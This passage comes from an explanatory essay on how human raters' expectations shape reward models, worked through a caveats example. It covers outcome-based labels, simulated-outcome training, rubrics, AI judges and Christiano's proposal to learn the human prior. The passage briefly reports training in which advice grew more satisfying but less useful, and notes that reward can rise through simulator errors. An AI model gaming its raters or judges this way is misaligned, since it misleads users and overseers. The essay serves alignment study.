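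$$6a + 36b = r(6) - r(0) \qquad\qquad 10a + 100b = r(10) - r(0)$$

With true quality, the differences are 36 and 20, so $a = 12$ and $b = -1$, which is the correct curve. The rater who extends a line estimates differences of 48 and 80, so $a = 8$ and $b = 0$. The reward model could have learned a peak, but these labels fit a straight line. Comparing extremes and midpoints therefore helps only if raters know how the answers turned out.

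Some outcomes would teach them much more than others. Suppose, as before, that a rater initially considers the curve 80 times less likely than the line, and that individual outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 10 points:

| Caveats | Quality if the line is right | Quality if the curve is right | Typical outcomes needed to favor the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | About 220 |
| 6 | 50 | 36 | 5 |
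| 10 | 82 | 20 | 1 |

One outcome at ten caveats is enough to show that the line doesn't continue. But a rater who considers other curves still wouldn't know where quality peaks, so they also need outcomes near the middle. Because outcomes vary, one outcome for each number of caveats could mislead them. Single outcomes for six and ten caveats would appear in the wrong order about 13% of the time, compared with about 1% for averages of four outcomes each.

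The rater would need to see what happened to people who relied on the answers, such as whether readers of the ten-caveat answer found the one warning that applied to them and acted on it. Rereading the answer would not show this, because a long list of warnings looks careful whether or not it helps. The outcomes should come from similar readers and include failures as well as successes. Keeping the outcomes on the screen would also help, since people in León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas's experiment made about half as much error when the data stayed in view.

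Real outcomes can take months to appear, and letting people act on bad advice may be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the outcomes, using language models as both the customers and the evaluators. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses. When the evaluators judged the advice before seeing the result of a customer's decision, satisfaction rose during training but the advice became less useful. Satisfaction and usefulness both improved when the evaluators saw the result first.

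Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot can't influence the simulated outcome by making misleading claims, so training doesn't reward it for distorting the simulator's predictions. But the simulator's errors can still raise the chatbot's reward. If the simulator also extended the line in the caveats example, it would predict a quality of 82 for ten caveats, and training would push the chatbot toward writing ten. Simulation protects better against persuasive answers than against an expectation that the simulator shares with people.

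Comparisons also need to separate features that usually occur together. Suppose every answer with six caveats has 300 words and every answer with ten has 500. Developers then can't tell from the labels whether raters care about caveats or length. Adding an answer with ten caveats and 300 words would separate the two. But five features at three levels each already have 243 combinations, so developers would have to decide which features are most likely to interact.

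### Written principles and AI judges

Many developers give raters written principles, or have an AI model score answers against a list of criteria (a rubric). A principle such as "mention the relevant risks" doesn't specify how many caveats are too many, so the rater has to decide, and the rater's prior can affect the label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues, which found that raters have considerable discretion in interpreting principles and often reach different judgements.

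A precise criterion shifts some judgment from the rater to the person who writes it. "One point for each risk mentioned" assumes that more caveats are always better, while "Deduct a point if a reader would struggle to find the main warning" allows for the possibility that too many make an answer worse. A badly chosen criterion affects every answer that the rubric scores, but other people can read the rubric, dispute it and test it against outcomes before training begins, which they can't do with the unstated guesses behind thousands of labels. Rubric authors may still share the raters' expectations. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues mentioned earlier, criteria that rewarded answers for containing something carried about 90% of the weight.

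An AI judge has its own expectations, some of which may come from pretraining. In Horter and colleagues' larger experiment, the judge systematically rated the right answer as the more biased one for some kinds of bias. The researchers checked it on 20 labelled examples of each kind and reversed its scores where necessary. They could do this because the questions had known answers. If nobody can check the answers, a developer wouldn't know which scores to reverse.

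Horter and colleagues are fairly optimistic about AI judges. They argue that language models don't face the limits on time and attention that lead people to use mental shortcuts. They also expect models to be better at detecting a bias than at avoiding it, because the training text probably discusses how to detect one. That is plausible for well-known errors such as the gambler's fallacy, but less so for an expectation about caveats that people rarely describe as a bias. A judge trained on human text might also be biased toward rising lines, like the network that Jagadish and colleagues trained on a language model's examples.

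A model could also help human raters without replacing them. UK AISI asks in its agenda whether people could tell which of two copies of a strong model was right if one pointed out flaws in the other's argument. A rater might not consider that ten caveats hide the important warning until a critic model raises the possibility. The rater would still have to judge whether the criticism was true. UK AISI warns that people may ignore an AI assistant's help or follow it slavishly, and two copies of the same model may miss the same flaw.

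### Transferring the human prior on purpose

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed almost the opposite in 2020. He wanted to give neural networks the human prior because he was concerned that they generalize from a worse one. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, illustrated it with huskies. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, a network may learn that a white lower half means "husky" and then fail to recognize a husky on grass. People would find that rule absurd even if they had never heard of huskies. The rule fits the training photographs as well as a sensible one does, so only a prior can favor the sensible one.

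The proposal is to search for a set of written background assumptions, $Z$, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$\log p_H(Z) + \sum_i \log p_H(y_i \mid x_i, Z)$$

Here $p_H(Z)$ is how plausible people find the assumptions. The other term is the probability that people would give to the correct answer $y_i$ for each known case $x_i$ if they accepted those assumptions. Models trained on people's answers to these two questions would do most of the calculation, so no one would have to read all the data. People would then use the best $Z$ to extrapolate to a sample of new cases, and a network trained to imitate their judgments would only have to interpolate to more cases of the same kind.

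This could correct some of a rater's mistakes while keeping their prior. In the caveats example, the curve becomes as likely as the line after about 310 outcomes for familiar answers. Few raters could remember that many, but a machine could easily use thousands. The machine would need real outcomes rather than preference labels, which record the rater's guesses.

The husky example is a good reason to treat the human prior as useful as well as a source of error. Wynn and colleagues' finding that human-like similarities help a program extend human values also supports this. Neither result shows that people's expectations are better than a network's in every domain, and with the straight-line bias they may be worse.

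The proposal also faces practical objections. People are poor at judging the plausibility of long lists of interdependent claims. The assumptions might fill more text than anyone could read, and much of what people know about recognizing a dog is hard to put into words. Christiano suggested that AI systems could help people with these assumptions, but that help would have to be trustworthy. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later review, points out that Christiano described the main ideas at a very high level and left many details to be worked out.

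Supporters reply that people can adopt a network's prior for any question where they conclude, with AI help, that it is better than their own. But they would first have to notice that their own prior was unreliable for that question. The rater in the caveats example has little reason to suspect this before seeing how answers with more than four caveats turn out.
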